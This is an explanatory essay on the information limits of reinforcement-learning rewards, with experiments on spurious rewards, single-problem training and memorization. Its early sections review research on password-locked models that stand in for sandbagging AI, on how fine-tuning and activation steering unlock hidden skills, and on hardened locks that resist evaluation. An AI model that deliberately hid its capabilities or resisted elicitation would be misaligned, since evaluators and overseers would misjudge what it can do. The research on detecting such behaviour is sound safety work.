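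Fifty rounds produce 32,000 rewards. At one bit each on average, they could carry up to 32,000 bits, twenty times the limit for the eight demonstrations, but they carry almost no information if the model nearly always fails. The skill was already in the weights, and a few demonstrations brought most of it out. A failure of reinforcement learning on such a model therefore shows only that its attempts were too poor to learn from. Reinforcement learning was much more effective after fine-tuning on a few solutions of middling quality.

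### What later experiments changed

Most of the password-locked models of 2024 had about seven billion weights, and fine-tuning was the main way to unlock them. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and steering. They reported that prompting recovered hidden skills on multiple-choice questions but steering didn't. They reported success on writing code only with fine-tuning, which they recommended to evaluators.

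The result for fine-tuning has held up on larger models. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on school-level science questions. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap between the scores with and without the password. More than 100% means the model did better than it had with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted method.

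The result for steering has not held up. Steering usually means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. Le and colleagues instead recorded that activity with and without the password, found the direction in which the two differed on average, and set the activity along that direction to its value when the password is present. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on the same eleven models without changing any weights. It also worked on the locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but only partly on their Gemma model.

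When Le and colleagues moved one model gradually from the locked value to the unlocked one, its accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way and then jumped. The lock behaves much like a two-position switch, which fits the earlier picture of elicitation as naming a procedure already in the weights. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied three models that they had made underperform by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Changing the activity at only one layer was enough to unlock the skill in 28 of 33 runs. The unlocking involved no training, so it can't have taught the models the skill.

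The method is less useful to an evaluator who has never seen the model do its best, because the value to set has to be taken from recordings of the model. Two to five pairs of recordings are enough, but half of the recordings must show the model answering honestly. Without the password, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about dangerous knowledge.

### Whether the lock is too easy to open

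These locks are added to a capable model with a small amount of fine-tuning, and the model has been trained to give good answers when it sees the password. Undoing that fine-tuning may take much less information than eliciting a skill that pretraining left hidden. If so, eight demonstrations are enough to reverse a recent change, but we can infer little from that about base models in general.

Unrelated training may remove some planted behaviours. Basani, Tan and Li warn that fine-tuning a model to audit it can erase the behaviour under study and create an illusion of success. Greenblatt and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks, although these answers contain no information about the hidden skill. The effect was strongest when training lasted four times as long. It was small compared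 with the effect of good demonstrations, so it can explain only a little of the main result.

Their fuller reply is an experiment that varies when the lock is added. They trained small networks, with 18 million weights, to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. Without the password, the networks had to skip half of the 32 functions. Some networks learned the skill first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still only a small amount. A factor of four is minor if elicitation and teaching differ by orders of magnitude, as the experiments on EDL suggest.

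This answers the worry that the lock is shallow, but only for a toy task. It doesn't answer the worry about practice, because these networks had also seen correct answers behind the password throughout training. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge in a post about the research that a model that hid a skill strategically might never have seen examples of good performance, and would have to infer from general knowledge what it looks like. They still expected about 100 ideal demonstrations to close 95% of the gap on tasks as narrow as MATH, though they thought future models might need more or fewer than locked ones. A model that deliberately resisted training could be harder to unlock than these experiments suggest.

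Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about innocent failures, in which a model has a skill but nothing in its training made that skill prominent. This case matters most for judging ordinary post-training. The password experiments are best read as showing how little training elicitation can take when the skill is well practised and the model needs only a cue. Eliciting a skill that training never made prominent could take much more, and these experiments don't show how much.

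### Cheap gains that aren't elicitation, and skills that stay hidden

Password-locked models show that a few bits of training can elicit a stored skill, but a large gain from a few bits does not always mean the skill was already there. One task in Taylor and colleagues' contest was tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. After training on a single demonstration, most models drew or won nearly every game, including models with no hidden skill. The opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the moves it had seen. A player who moves first chooses among at most 9, then 7, 5, 3 and 1 squares, which makes 945 possible sequences, and picking one takes fewer than ten bits. The demonstration raised the score from poor to nearly perfect by supplying a sequence that worked.

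Other gains are harder to classify. One demonstration raised the score of Baobab, a model with no lock, by 10 percentage points on a difficult science test. This may have been ordinary elicitation, so the team couldn't treat a jump in the score as proof of sandbagging. They also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest test score, which makes small gains look larger than they are. Even with access to training, they classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to test the others.

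The same problem affects the locked models. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 13 percentage points, and one demonstration raised it by about 35. The lock accounts for only the first 13 points of that gain. The rest could come from further skill that the original model seldom used or from something useful in the demonstration, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. "Elicitation by construction" therefore covers only gains up to the score with the password. A matched model without the planted behaviour gives a better baseline. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses one, training a small share of the weights in both models and comparing how quickly they pick up the behaviour.

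Failing to unlock a model doesn't prove that the skill is absent either. Hofstätter and colleagues also built a hardened lock, using extra training that disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. When Le and colleagues made their own version, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, even though the model's accuracy with the password was still within four percentage points of the original. Le and colleagues also tested the hardened model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Adjusting its internal activity seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only the chosen letter, but the text that followed was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

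Tan and colleagues then restored the full skill in hardened versions of all three of their models, again without changing any weights. They recorded the internal activity that the password produces in each model, then inserted it while the model worked on prompts without the password. An evaluator who had only fine-tuned the models on demonstrations would have seen almost no improvement, and might have concluded that the models still had to learn the subject.

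## How much information a reward can carry

EDL doesn't cover reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but we can still use the Alice and Bob story to find an upper limit on how much information the rewards can carry.

### Rebuilding a model from its rewards

Suppose Alice has trained a model by policy gradient and Bob wants a copy. He has the base model, the prompts, the training code and the random seed that settles which tokens the model samples. He has no answer key, so he can't score anything himself. He can still rebuild her model:

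1. Bob runs the base model on the first batch of prompts. With the same weights and the same seed, he gets exactly the answers that Alice got.
2. Alice sends him one digit for each answer, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. Bob uses the answers and the digits to calculate the change in the weights, and his copy matches hers again.
4. They repeat this for every batch. The updated weights and the seed determine the next answers, so Alice only ever has to send scores.

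After N episodes Alice has sent N digits and Bob has her final weights. There are 2^N possible strings of N digits, so the run could have ended in at most 2^N different models, and N bits are enough to specify one of them. If W stands for the final weights, r1 to rN for the rewards and H for entropy, then

H(W) ≤ H(r1, …, rN) ≤ N bits.

The first inequality holds because the rewards determine the weights, and a calculation can't produce more information than went into it (the *data-processing inequality*). *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the same step to prove how many samples a learner needs. There, the learner's observations and internal randomness determine the policy it returns, so the policy adds no information to them.

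Fixing the seed matters because sampling a thousand-token answer involves many random choices, each of which leaves a trace in the weights. Recording those traces would take many bits, but they contain no information about which answers are right.

Thinking Machines applies the inequality to a single update. In the simplest policy gradient, the update is a vector multiplied by one number. The vector is the direction in which to move the weights to make the sampled answer more likely, and the number is the adjusted score, or *advantage*. The vector can have billions of entries and contain far more than one bit, but Bob can calculate every entry from the model's own answer. Only the advantage depends on how the answers were scored, so the update can't contain more information about the scoring than the advantage does. A penalty for diverging from the base model adds no information about the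 scoring either, since Bob has both models and can calculate the penalty.

At no more than one bit per episode, the ceiling for a whole run, in bits, is its number of episodes. Thinking Machines' run on competition mathematics had 320,000 episodes, so its ceiling was 320,000 bits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at every question. That makes about 5.3 million episodes and at most 5.3 million bits.

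### Rewards that everyone expected

A yes-or-no reward carries one bit on average only when success and failure are equally likely. The table gives the average for lower pass rates, along with the surprisals of success and failure used to calculate it.

| Pass rate | Surprise of a success | Surprise of a failure | Average per reward | Rewards needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
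| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.469 bits | about 2 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.014 bits | 0.081 bits | about 12 |
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 0.0014 bits | 0.011 bits | about 88 |

Swapping the success and failure rates doesn't change the average, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time gets 0.081 bits per reward, the same as one that succeeds 1% of the time. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero had succeeded 1% of the time throughout its training, its 5.3 million rewards could have conveyed only about 430,000 bits.

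These averages have to be taken problem by problem. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half has an overall pass rate of 50%, but its rewards carry no information to someone who knows which half it solves.

The averages in the table already include the greater surprise of rare successes, so the ceiling does not undervalue them, although some people object that it does. At a pass rate of 0.001, a success carries ten bits, but the model needs about a thousand attempts to get one.

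The training method may not use all ten bits, either. With 32 attempts per problem and a pass rate of 0.001, about 97% of the groups contain no success and leave the weights unchanged. When a group contains a single success, that success has an advantage of 1 − 1/32, or about 0.97, compared with about 0.5 for a success at a pass rate of 50%. The rare success therefore affects the update only about twice as strongly, although it carries ten times as much information. Some versions of the method also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which raises the ratio between the two advantages to about 5.6.

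Trainers can keep the average near one bit by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time and moving to harder ones as it improves. Self-play does this automatically in games, because an opponent of equal strength wins about half of them.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Counting one bit per attempt often overestimates the information in the rewards. Suppose a problem has one correct final answer, and 32 attempts end in M different answers. Either one of those M answers is correct or none is, so Alice can convey all 32 scores by picking one of M + 1 possibilities. That takes at most log2(33), or about 5 bits, instead of 32.

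This lowers the ceiling for Thinking Machines' run from 320,000 bits to about 50,000. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero the ceiling would fall from 5.3 million to about 1.4 million bits if every question had a single correct answer. The shortcut doesn't work for writing code, where 32 different programs may pass or fail in any combination.

The formula log2(B) needs more care because its sources define B differently. Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, credits Yingru Li with a ceiling of log2(B) bits per episode, where B is the batch size. Thinking Machines uses the same formula but defines B as the number of bins used to round the advantage. Under that definition the ceiling is correct, because a choice among B values can carry at most log2(B) bits.

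Substituting the batch size into the formula can give too low a value. For example, in a batch of two episodes with a 50% pass rate, subtracting the batch's average score from each score gives the first episode an advantage of 0 half the time, +0.5 a quarter of the time and −0.5 a quarter of the time. The entropy of that advantage is 1.5 bits, but the formula gives log2(2) = 1 bit.

For larger batches, the formula gives a much looser bound than necessary. It allows 5 bits per episode for a batch of 32, or 160 bits in total, but 32 yes-or-no rewards can carry at most 32 bits. The formula counts the same rewards repeatedly, because every advantage depends on the average reward of the whole batch. For yes-or-no rewards, one bit per episode is a simpler and safer limit.

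### What a label would have told the model

Suppose a model has to memorize a number between 1 and 1,024. A label gives it the number, which supplies 10 bits. If the model can only guess and be told "right" or "wrong", it needs about 512 attempts on average, even if it never repeats a guess. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, describes 60 small training runs on a task of this kind. The results supported the prediction that the number of episodes needed grows with the range of possible values for yes-or-no rewards but not for labels.

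The post also describes the reward as "too high/too low", which would be a very different signal. If the replies were "above" or "not above", a good guesser would eliminate half of the remaining candidates with each attempt and find the number in ten. Both kinds of reply can carry at most one bit, but "right or wrong" starts out carrying only about 0.011 bits because the reply is almost always "wrong".

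A popular chart extends this comparison to every pass rate. It plots the label's information as log2(1/p) bits, where p is the model's probability of the correct answer, and the reward's as the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. At low pass rates, the label carries far more bits than the reward. Above 50%, the reward appears to carry more. At p = 0.9, for example, the label gets 0.15 bits and the reward 0.47.

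A reward can't carry more information than the correct label, because anyone who has the label can work out whether the model's guess matches it. The chart suggests otherwise because it compares the surprise of one particular label, the one the model expected, with an average over both possible rewards, when the label's surprise should be averaged too. If the model gives 90% to one answer and 1% to each of ten others, a label carries 0.80 bits on average, while the reward for guessing the most likely answer carries 0.47. If only two answers are possible, the label and the reward carry the same amount, because ruling out one answer reveals the other.

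### Longer answers and fewer bits per token

The ceiling applies to a whole episode, however long it is. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord works out what this means for training efficiency. In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets a new token to learn from at every step. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits if all tokens are equally likely, and about 11 if the model accounts for how common each one is. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

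In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the whole answer before it gets its score. Ord notes that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, and that a version released in May 2025 used about 23,000. The score therefore provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that each attempt uses a million tokens, so the score would provide less than one bit per million tokens.

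Ord's figure of 3 bits per token for pretraining is uncertain. As a check, he divides GPT-4's storage, which he puts at about 10^12 weights and 3 × 10^13 bits, by about 10^13 tokens of training text. This assumes that each weight holds about 30 bits. Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight, which would lower the result to 0.2 bits per token. The conclusion still holds, because even at 0.2 bits, pretraining would offer 2,000 times as much information per token as a reinforcement learning episode of 10,000 tokens, and 200,000 times as much as an episode of a million.

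The gap can also widen during a run. In Thinking Machines' experiments, the models' answers got longer as training went on. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, the total number of tokens grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times as many tokens yield only ten times as many rewards.

Ord treats these figures as upper bounds on how much a model learns. His best guess is that reinforcement learning gives models depth in the tasks they train on, but less breadth than pretraining did. He points to DeepMind's Atari agents, which became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another.

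Telling elicitation from teaching depends on the total number of bits supplied, not the rate per token. At a low rate, each bit takes more tokens, but a company that runs enough episodes can still supply millions of bits.

### Scores with more than two values

A trainer can use rewards with more than two possible values. Suppose the trainer runs a program on ten unit tests. Reporting only whether it passed all of them conveys at most one bit, reporting how many it passed conveys at most log2(11), or about 3.5 bits, and reporting the result of each test conveys at most ten bits. The actual amount can be lower. If one bug makes the program crash on every test, all ten results are the same, and they carry no more information than a single result would.

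A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits. Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from it, which seems right because the last digits of a score rarely mean anything.

Scoring each step of an answer further raises the limit on how much information the reward can carry. If every token in a thousand-token answer were marked right or wrong, the marks could carry up to a thousand bits, about as much as a demonstration of the same length. *Learning to Think* (Wang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) divides an answer into stages and rewards each stage for the information it adds to the model's parameters, to get good reasoning from fewer tokens.

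Many algorithms give each token its own advantage, and Lu writes that this raises the ceiling on information to the entropy of the rewards over all the steps. If the only reward comes at the end, however, that entropy is still at most one bit. An algorithm may learn to estimate partway through an answer whether it is going well, and may use the estimates to decide which tokens get credit. But it learned to make those estimates from earlier rewards, so Bob could reproduce them without another message from Alice. The estimates can help the model make much better use of the bits it already has, but they add no new ones. Separate marks for each step from a person or a checker do add information.

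Thinking Machines also points out that the limit of about one bit per episode applies to policy gradients and may not hold for reinforcement learning in general. An agent can learn to predict what it will observe after each action, which supplies information at every step even if it never gets a reward.

### Information that bypasses the reward

Bob could rebuild Alice's model because he already had everything except the scores. In practice, the model may have learned from some of the things he had.

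Tool use shows most clearly how training can add more information to a model than the reward carries. Suppose a model searches a database during an episode, finds a four-digit code it has never seen, puts it in its answer and gets a reward of 1. The update makes that answer more likely, so the code, which is about 13 bits, may end up in the weights, although the reward carried at most one bit on average. The model may instead learn mainly to copy from search results, and a test without the database would show which happened. Either way, Bob can't reproduce the run unless Alice also sends him what the database returned. The same applies to error messages, web pages and replies from users.

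Prompts contain information too. At about one bit per token, 10,000 problems of 200 tokens each contain 2 million bits, over six times the 320,000 that their rewards could carry. Most of this information is specific to each problem, such as the speed of a train or the sides of a triangle, but a problem may also state a theorem or define a term that the model didn't know.

The answer key sets a second limit: the rewards can't convey more information than the key and the checking program contain. If Bob had both, he could score every answer himself, and Alice would have nothing to send. For 10,000 problems whose answers take 15 bits each, the limit is 150,000 bits plus the length of the checking program, even if the model goes through the problems a hundred times. If the trainer also shows the model the correct solution after a failed attempt, that solution is a demonstration, and its bits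 have to be counted as such.

### Few bits, all about success

This makes it puzzling that reinforcement learning works so well. The 2026 blog post mentioned earlier starts from this puzzle. Its author observes that reinforcement learning often produces large gains within ten steps, while pretraining would achieve almost nothing in that many, and explains the success by saying that the reward bits all concern the task.

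The core of the explanation is sound. Most of the bits in a worked solution are specific to that problem, as with the demonstrations that unlocked the password-locked models. If only ten bits concern the method, the solution gives no more information for choosing a method than ten rewards that each supply one bit about it.

Even if all the bits in a reward are about success, they aren't all useful. A single score at the end doesn't show which tokens made an answer succeed, and a simple policy gradient makes all of a successful answer's tokens more likely, including mistakes that didn't affect the result. A model that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one that reasons well. Some models even improve when the rewards are random, and that gain can't come from bits about the task.

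Fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers usually improves it less than policy gradients do. The post offers this comparison as evidence, and its author argues that a count of bits per token would predict the opposite, since fine-tuning gets a loss on every token. A proper count would not predict that, because the model wrote the answers itself and Bob needs to know only which ones succeeded. He can rebuild either model from the same string of digits, so both methods have the same limit on how much information they can supply. They differ in how well they use that information. One likely reason is that fine-tuning on successes ignores the failures, while a policy gradient also makes failed answers less likely.

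The rest of the explanation is conjecture, and the author labels the post speculative. The post compares training to a descent through valleys that contain smaller valleys. In pretraining, the noise from predicting irrelevant tokens would keep the model bouncing over the entrances to the smaller valleys, while a reward aimed at one task would let it drop into the right one. As support, the post cites the sudden improvement in pretraining when trainers lower the learning rate, which also reduces noise. The analogy is reasonable, but the post reports no measurement of signal and noise in either kind of training. Such a measurement could show, for example, whether updates from rewards are more consistent with one another than updates from demonstrations of the same task.

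### Why few bits can still be enough to teach

The ceiling is often taken as an argument that reinforcement learning can only elicit. (The reasoning goes like this: if a model almost never succeeds, the rewards carry almost nothing and it can't learn, so anything it does learn must be something it could already do at a reasonable rate.)

The totals don't support this. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's ceiling of 5.3 million bits is about 666 kilobytes, or the information in roughly forty novels at one bit per token. That is more than a hundred times the 50,000 bits in the new procedure imagined at the start, and even the lower ceiling of 1.4 million bits is 27 times as much. Nobody knows how much of this capacity the training used, but the ceiling leaves room for a great deal of teaching.

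A model can also succeed at a reasonable rate without already having the skill. For example, a model that knows no chemistry can guess at random on chemistry questions with four options and pass 25% of the time, so a reward carries 0.81 bits, close to the maximum. By trying options and keeping those that earn a reward, it can learn the correct answer to each question in at most three attempts.

Pass rates also change during training. A model that improves on problems it solves 10% of the time may begin to solve harder ones it had never solved, and reinforcement learning can then reward those solutions too. The ceiling doesn't rule out language models building new skills in stages like this, but whether they do is a question for experiments.

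The ceiling is much more informative for short runs. Ten steps at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's batch size produce 5,120 rewards, which can convey at most 640 bytes. That is close to the size of the 545-byte program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics. If a model improves across a broad range of problems after ten such steps, and it received no information from tools, most of what it needed must have been in the base model or the prompts.

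### Learning from nothing

A learner that starts with no knowledge of its world needs far more bits than one that has to choose among stored procedures. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) work out how many bits the best behaviour contains in a world with n states. In each state, an agent chooses among m actions, which lead to other states with unknown probabilities. Some states are more rewarding than others. A policy here is a list of one action for each state, so there are m^n possible policies.

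The researchers assume that every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. They then prove that each policy is the best one in an equal share of the possible worlds. The proof takes a world in which one policy is best and swaps the effects of its actions with those of another policy, which produces an equally likely world in which the other policy is best. Finding out which policy is best therefore narrows the possible worlds to one part in m^n, which is worth exactly

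log2(m^n) = n × log2(m) bits.

With 1,000 states and four actions, the best policy contains 2,000 bits about the world. A learner that got only a yes-or-no score at the end of each episode would need at least 2,000 episodes to find it reliably, and many more if it rarely succeeded. Choosing one of 1,024 stored procedures takes ten bits in comparison. (An agent that can watch which state follows each action gets information from that as well, and may need fewer episodes.)

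A similar result holds for a player choosing among K slot machines who wants to lose as little as possible while finding out which ones pay well. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) proves that getting close to the smallest achievable loss requires learning on the order of K bits about which machines are good. If the player plans plays in batches and remembers only W bits from one batch to the next, B batches can carry at most B × W bits. This limit comes from the player's memory, whereas the limit in policy-gradient training comes from the reward.

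Harwood and colleagues' theorem applies to a world without regularities, where knowing the best action in one state doesn't help predict the best action in another. It also concerns only the best policy, and a merely good one may contain less information. Most tasks that people care about have many regularities, so a learner can do well in them with much less than n × log2(m) bits.

Go is an extreme example. It has an enormous number of possible positions, but its rules fit on a page and are enough to determine who won a game. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. If Bob has the rules, the starting network, the training code and the seed, he can rebuild the final program without any message from Alice, because every reward follows from the rules. Counted this way, the training supplied zero bits. Yet the starting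 network couldn't play Go, so nobody would say that the training elicited a skill the network already had.

The skill came from the enormous amount of computation it takes to work out good moves from the rules, and training stored the results in the weights. The same can happen with mathematical proofs, where a fixed program can check every step without an answer key. A small number of bits is therefore good evidence of elicitation only when the training also involved little search, a condition that ten steps of reinforcement learning meet much better than millions of episodes.

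## Training on random rewards or on a single problem

Researchers can test how much of a gain depends on the rewards by replacing them with coin flips. Each flip still carries one bit, but it is unrelated to whether the answer was right. In the Alice and Bob story, Bob could generate the flips himself from the shared random seed, so Alice would have nothing to send. If the model still improves, the gain must come from its own weights, the prompts or a bias in the training procedure.

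In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that if the rewards are independent of the answers, and nobody uses the answer key to decide when to stop or which run to keep, then swapping in a different answer key leaves the training unchanged. The condition about choosing runs is easy to break. Someone who trains 32 models on random rewards and keeps the one with the best test score has supplied up to five bits about correctness.

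### Five kinds of reward

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, for 300 steps. Each step used 64 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 307,200 rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how many percentage points it gained with each kind of reward.

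| What earned a reward of 1 | Information from the answer key | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | At most one bit per attempt | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | None | 27.1 |
| The base model's most common answer, using only problems where it is wrong | Which problems to include | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | None | 21.4 |
| Any final answer in the requested box | None | 13.8 |

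Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers still reinforces mostly sound reasoning, because many of those answers are close to the right ones. The model also has to produce a readable final answer to earn any reward.

Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B gained substantially only from true rewards, and random or wrong rewards left most Llama models' scores flat or lowered them. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect shrank on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. True rewards clearly did better there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

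### A useful habit that the model already had

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program in 65% of its answers and predicted its output because it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of these answers right, compared with 28% of those without code. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 96%.

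If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, which is nearly half of the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as one possible cause of the rest.

A prompt can bring out the same habit. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points with no training. That sentence is about seven tokens long, so it contains at most about 120 bits, even if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.2-3B-Instruct from 36.8% to 8.2%, so the benefit depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

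### How clipping could turn noise into a trend

Random rewards should cancel out over many attempts because, measured against the group's average, they raise the probability of any given answer as much as they lower it. Shao and colleagues propose that a bias comes from *clipping*, a limit built into group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy gradient method they used.

In these runs, GRPO updates the weights eight times after sampling each batch of answers. Clipping limits how much each token's probability can change during those updates to 20% in either direction. Once a token's probability passes one of these limits, only advantages that push it back still affect it, which means negative ones above the upper limit and positive ones below the lower limit.

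These limits are proportional to the token's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, so after a small rise it can only be pushed down. A token that starts at 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never restricts it. Over many updates, the model would shift towards tokens that were already likely. This would help Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose most common habit is a good one, but do little for a model without such a habit.

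When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. But their three methods had side effects that make this result harder to interpret. In two, they changed the batch sizes so that clipping never occurred, which also cut the number of updates to an eighth. In the third, they deleted clipping from the code, and the runs became erratic, with some reaching high accuracy by chance.

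Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to be a learning signal. In their account, clipping makes output less varied, which doesn't reliably make it more accurate. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and argue that stronger models benefit more because fewer of their wrong answers are rewarded by luck. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made performance worse.

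Mao and colleagues tested whether luck of this kind is enough. They trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so the same wrong answers received rewards. One version came from the end of main pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding more task-focused text. On synthetic arithmetic problems, the later version gained more on average: 4.5 points against 0.6 with answers generated by the earlier version, and 13.7 against 2.9 with answers generated by the later one. The gain therefore depends on something about the model being trained, and not only on the quality of the sampled answers.

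The prompt also matters. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%. The instruction contains no arithmetic, so it can only have elicited something the model had already learned.

### One problem, attempted two million times

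In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the true rewards but cut the training set to a single problem. One problem they used was to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The answer key gives 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could nearly solve this problem before training. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 about 58% of the time and 12.8 about 6%.

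Each training step used 128 copies of the problem with eight attempts at each, for 1,024 rewards. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to a peak of 74.0% after 1,860 steps. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, brought the score to 75.2%.

By then the run had received 1.9 million rewards, but rewards can't convey more information than the answer key and the checking program contain. This key has a single entry, 12.8. The base model gives that answer about one time in sixteen, so the entry supplies about four bits.

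A full count should also include the text of the problem, which is about a hundred tokens long and so contains at most about 1,700 bits by the same generous count used for the Python sentence. Choosing that problem from 1,209 adds about ten bits, and choosing the best of a hundred saved versions of the model adds about seven. The total is at most about 1,720 bits for a gain of 38 points. The choice of problem hardly mattered, because most of the others tested raised the score by about 30 points or more.

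Wang and colleagues then changed the answer key. With 12.7 in place of 12.8, the best score was 73.4%, close to the 74.8% that the original key gave in this comparison. When the key was a large number that the model never guessed, no attempt earned a reward, but the score reached 64.4%. The training procedure also included a term that encourages varied output, and this term alone raised the score to 63.4% in 20 steps. About 28 points of the 39-point gain therefore required no reward. A key of 4, which is wrong but which the model could learn to give, produced only 57.0%, less than training with no reward.

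The policy gradient without the variety term reached 71.8%, so the two parts of the training produce largely the same improvement in different ways. By step 100 the model was already solving the sail problem almost every time, but its average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. By the end, its solutions to the sail problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems stayed readable.

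*One Sample to Rule Them All*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that training on one well-chosen math problem also improves performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and attributes this to the reasoning skills the problem exercises. Such broad improvement from a single problem suggests elicitation, as with the password-locked models that regained their coding after training on mathematics. The improvement also depends on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only five points on MATH-500 from the sail problem, and the method often failed when Shao and colleagues tried it on other model families.

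### Remembered answers

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave it only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none and answered 2% correctly.

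Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorized. True rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, with small gains on the 5-step problems that mostly disappeared on the 10-step ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 were mainly recall. However, the new experiment also changed the true reward. The answers had long decimal expansions that the model almost never got exactly right, so the reward scored how close each answer was, which can carry more information than marking it right or wrong.

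Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found further evidence for recall inside the model. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, they report that as Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong rewards, it became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems and worse at predicting the text of the problems. They could strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting particular units in the model's middle layers, and Llama did not show this pattern. But they treated every question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

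Recall can't account for every case, because Mao and colleagues got large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, though only in some versions of OLMo-2 and in some runs. In the most responsive version, scores rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5% in four of eight runs. Across twelve versions from the same stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three.

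Training that brings out a memorized answer is still elicitation, since the answer was already in the weights. But it doesn't elicit mathematical skill, and it won't help with a new problem. Counting bits can't distinguish eliciting a memorized answer from eliciting skill, because both take very little information.

### Answers in the wrong format

Some of the gain may come from a poor starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template, a set of markers that frames the prompt as a conversation, sharply lowered the score of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Much of the model's improvement under reinforcement learning only brought it back to the level it had reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the scores in those papers with official or standardized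 ones. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt containing a few worked examples, which requires no training.

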